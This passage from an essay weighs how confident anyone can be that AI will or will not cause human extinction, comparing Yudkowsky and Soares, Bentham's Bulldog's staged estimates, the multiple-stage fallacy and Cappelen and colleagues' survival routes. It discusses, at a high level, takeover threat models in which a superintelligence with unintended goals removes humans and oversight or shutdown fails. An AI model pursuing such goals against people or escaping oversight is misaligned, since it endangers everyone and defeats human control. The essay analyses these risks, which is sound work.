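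The verdict also depends on how much detail people use to describe the outcomes. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below Borel's threshold, yet one of them will win. Likewise, the probability of each detailed story of a long and safe future may be small enough to ignore, while the probability that one of them comes true is not.

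## Whether AI will cause human extinction

Thorstad left AI out of his paper on the time of perils, but AI is the main reason many people think this century is dangerous. People in this debate claim near certainty in both directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, so they were more than 99 percent sure it would not.

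### What each side claims

The book's full thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The title leaves out the conditions about techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards an AI for what it does but doesn't determine what it will end up wanting. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to care about smooth arm movements or approving looks. They argue that, for most such goals, a superintelligence would do better without humans, who use resources and might interfere, and would be able to get rid of them.

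Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic in 2022. In a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He called it obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building AI whose goals are good for people.

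Because the thesis is conditional, a person can be nearly certain of it without being nearly certain of extinction. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the thesis, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will build such an AI, should put the probability of extinction by this route at about 50 percent. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes this distinction in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He explains that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the thesis "an easy call", but not whether humanity will build superintelligence soon, and MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban.

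Harms also says that a non-expert who reads this one short book and becomes as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake. The authors' confidence comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. But as with irreducible risks, a failed search can justify near certainty by itself only if the search would almost certainly have found any solution that existed. It is hard to believe that a search by a small, young field would have done so, so the arguments about training and goals have to justify most of the confidence.

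Most published estimates lie between the extremes. The tournament's experts gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median was about 5 percent, but the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. Both sets of answers predate the book, and either group may have changed its mind since. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book, reports about 10 percent for Ord, 20 percent for Shulman, and one in three for Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

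Disagreement on this scale makes very low estimates hard to keep. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who starts at 1 percent, then decides there is a 90 percent chance that this figure is right, an 8 percent chance that the right figure is zero, and a 2 percent chance that it is 30 percent. The person's credence should rise by half, to 1.5 percent, even though zero got four times as much weight as 30 percent.

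### Five chances to avoid disaster

Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself a "rosy optimist", bases his own estimate on five things that could prevent a catastrophe. He gives each a probability that assumes everything above it in the table has failed.

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10 percent | 90 percent |
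| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70 percent | 27 percent |
| Better alignment methods work | 70 percent | 8.1 percent |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60 percent | 3.2 percent |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20 percent | 2.6 percent |

He is therefore about 97 percent sure that misaligned AI will not kill or disempower everyone, which falls short of near certainty. He also sees about an 8 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through human misuse.

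He uses the same five stages against Yudkowsky and Soares. If things have a 90 percent chance of going wrong at every stage, they go wrong at all five with a probability of only 59 percent. At 80 percent per stage, the figure is 33 percent. To be 99 percent sure of disaster, a person would have to average 99.8 percent per stage, whereas a risk below 1 percent requires an average of only about 40 percent. (The book's thesis assumes that someone builds the AI, so it needs only the last four stages.)

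In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gets an even lower figure, about 1.6 percent, for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the stages are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. But someone can accept that and still have a much higher credence in catastrophe. Suppose they think there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 20 percent. They should think they probably live in a low-risk world, but their credence in catastrophe should be the average, 8.6 percent, and they should use that average when deciding what to do.

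### The multiple-stage fallacy

MIRI researchers have for years distrusted forecasts that multiply together the probabilities of several stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Trump had passed four by the time Yudkowsky criticized the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

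Yudkowsky argues that three habits lead people to underestimate the probability of an outcome when they split it into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. People judge the later stages without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely.

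The first habit matters most in Silver's case because the stages may share a common cause, such as the candidate's strength. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10 percent chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, and a 90 percent chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 40 percent chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage would then be 45.5 percent, close to Silver's figure. Using 45.5 percent for all six stages and multiplying gives a 0.9 percent chance of passing them all. But each stage Trump passes is evidence that he is a strong candidate, so the true chance is 7.7 percent. After he had passed four stages, the forecaster would give him a 74 percent chance of passing the last two, as the markets did.

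Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he agreed that people can make almost any event sound improbable by splitting it into enough stages and being falsely modest about each. But he argued that this doesn't discredit every calculation in stages, because people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. In his own calculation, he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the others had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI may still fail to kill everyone.

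He is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, as it was for AGB's periods of survival. One reader of Yudkowsky's post reported that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used this method all the time. Another reader complained that the name lets people dismiss an argument just because it has stages, without showing that any of its numbers is wrong.

Harms does criticize particular numbers. Bentham's Bulldog supports the third stage, better alignment methods, partly by saying that people can direct an AI's drives by rewarding the behaviour they want, as in reinforcement learning. But by that stage he has already assumed that ordinary training of this kind failed. If the two alignment stages rest on the same evidence, they should count as one. Assigning a single 70 percent probability to alignment working by either route would raise the final risk from 2.6 to 8.6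 percent.

The outcomes at different stages may also share a common cause. Suppose AI companies and governments are equally likely to be competent or careless. Competent ones succeed at the three middle stages with probabilities of 90, 90 and 85 percent, and careless ones with 50, 50 and 35 percent. The averages match the 70, 70 and 60 percent in the table, but the risk comes to 5.9 percent, because failure at one stage suggests that they are careless and so more likely to fail at the others. If Bentham's Bulldog already allowed for this when he chose his numbers, his estimate of 2.6 percent needs no change. It is hard for readers to tell whether he did, and probably not much easier for him.

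Harms gives an example of false modesty leading to too much pessimism. Someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and thinks 99 percent sounds reasonable for any year they know little about. Over the whole century, this gives a 63 percent chance of extinction.

The result also depends on which outcome people split up. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways that AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. States, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself might intend it, or it might happen without any such intent. Humanity survives only if it prevents all five. If it has a 90 percent chance of preventing each, given that it has prevented the others, its chance of survival is 59 percent. In the other list, the same 90 percent figure gives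 a 59 percent chance of disaster.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how confident someone must be in particular routes to survival to think the risk from AI is low. They describe four routes over the next few thousand years. Science may never produce AI powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban such AI (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI systems may have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). They use "destroy" to cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice.

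Humanity survives if any of the four routes succeeds, so the risk that it doesn't survive is the product of the four probabilities of failure. For each of the paper's imaginary people, the table gives the chance that each route succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 66 percent |
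| Believer in a ban | 5 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent | 48 percent |
| Believer in alignment | 10 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent |
| Moderate optimist | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 6.25 percent |
| Strong optimist | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 1 in 10,000 |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each route to survival a 5 to 25 percent chance, and put this person's estimate of the overall risk between 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent.

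Cappelen and colleagues see a serious obstacle on every route to human survival. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into AI, and each country has an incentive to keep going if the others stop. People and AI systems may come into conflict over resources, or over human attempts to control the systems. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, although it depends on fallible people and shutdown switches. Over 3,000 years, even a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 produces a total risk of 26 percent. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence.

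Their own method doesn't quite show that. For the risk to be below 1 percent, the four routes to survival need to average only about a 68 percent chance of working, which hardly sounds extreme. But 68 percent is hard to defend for oversight, because that figure assumes science, politics and alignment have all failed. Being 99 percent sure of destruction takes much more extreme estimates, with each route given no more than about a quarter of 1 percent.

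Cappelen and colleagues say that listing the ways humanity could survive puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the risk, because they now have to explain how humanity will survive. The list may well change who has to respond next in a discussion, but a list of the steps that lead to extinction would put the same burden on pessimists. Neither list changes how much evidence a credence of 1 or 99 percent needs.

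Critics have questioned whether the list of routes is complete and whether conflict would be so deadly. Leonard Dung pointed out that humanity might survive because well-behaved AI systems restrain the others, and concluded that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their published replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to a host's guesses about why a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, which will usually include the real reason. For the moderate optimist, a fifth route with a 20 percent chance would lower the risk from 6.25 to 5 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the missing routes would need a combined chance of more than 84 percent.

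Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals don't imply destruction, since nations often have them but seldom wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nations deter each other because they have comparable power, while humans may be unable to deter a superintelligence. They add that nations might also cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years.

### Confidence without a settled theory

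Perhaps nobody understands AI well enough to be more than 99 percent sure that it will or won't cause human extinction. A forum post, *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, says AI alignment researchers have not yet agreed on a basic theory. It argues that estimates from 10 to 90 percent are reasonable, and that anything more confident goes beyond what people understand.

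One reply describes an airliner whose pilots have lost every control except the throttle. Without a good theory of steering by throttle, they can't predict when or where the plane will come down, but they can predict that it will, and that few of the ways it could come down are good. Similarly, a beginner who plays the strongest chess program can't foresee its moves but can be more than 99 percent sure of losing.

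So someone can be nearly certain of an outcome without knowing the details. But the chess player relies on the record of earlier games and the pilots on extensive knowledge of planes, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Another reader asked how anyone had worked out that humanity was in an airliner. It could instead be in something like a ship, which may drift harmlessly when nobody can steer it.

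A more abstract reply is that most possible arrangements of the atoms in the solar system are worthless to humans, so someone with no idea what a superintelligence will do should expect a worthless one. This assumes that all the arrangements are about equally likely. Another reader noted that we can't conclude anything from the number of bad outcomes until we know how probable each one is. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and Bentham's Bulldog expects that if they reward friendly behaviour in enough different situations, they will mostly get a friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many different goals would produce the same friendly behaviour during training. They therefore disagree with him about how far training narrows the range of goals, and the field has no settled theory of this.

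Credences between 10 and 90 percent also need justification. For someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for extinction from any given new technology, reaching 10 percent takes stronger evidence (a Bayes factor of 111) than moving from 10 to 90 percent (a Bayes factor of 81).

Still, immaturity counts against near certainty because it makes a serious flaw in an argument more likely. Suppose that an argument, if sound, makes extinction certain once someone builds superintelligence, and that the risk would be 20 percent if the argument were flawed. To be 99 percent sure that superintelligence would cause extinction, a person could allow only a 1.25 percent chance of a flaw. An optimist whose argument, if sound, rules out extinction could allow a 5 percent chance of a flaw and still be 99 percent sure of survival, assuming the same 20 percent risk if the argument were flawed. The pessimist's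 standard is four times as strict, but both are demanding for arguments about a technology that nobody has built.

### Acting on uncertain numbers

Chappell thinks that uncertainty is a reason for caution. He considers it reasonable to assign at least a 1 percent chance to someone developing superintelligence within five years. In his view, even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions. One reader objected that the prior for any particular decade is far below 1 percent and that there is little evidence to overcome it. Chappell replied that decades are not all alike, and that it would be incredible to deny that the present one belongs among the 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence.

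Someone can be more than 99 percent sure that AI won't cause human extinction and still support spending a great deal to reduce the risk. With about eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent probability of extinction amounts to roughly 30 million expected deaths.

The size of the risk matters more to the choice of precautions. MacAskill, who has called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", wants to try many measures that each help a little. Suppose building a superintelligence would carry a 99 percent risk of extinction. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would still leave about 89 percent, and a ban would look far more attractive. If the risk were 20 percent, the same measure would reduce it to 18 percent, and people might reasonably prefer several such measures to giving up the technology's benefits.

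The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events from which to take a frequency, and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability. The American public's estimates were also far lower after a survey changed its format and added a list of examples. Forecasters' track records don't help much, because they come from questions that resolve within a few years. Waiting would also be a slow way to find out whose estimate is better. If one person gives superintelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving in the next decade and another gives it 0.002 percent, a decade without it favours the second person by a Bayes factor of only 1.02.

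The objection is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3 and 5 percent, but it applies equally to the estimates below 1 percent that people use to argue for doing nothing. Governments have to choose some policy, and they can compare costs and benefits across the whole range of estimates. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million lives in expectation using the superforecasters' estimate, and about 270 million using Lifland's.
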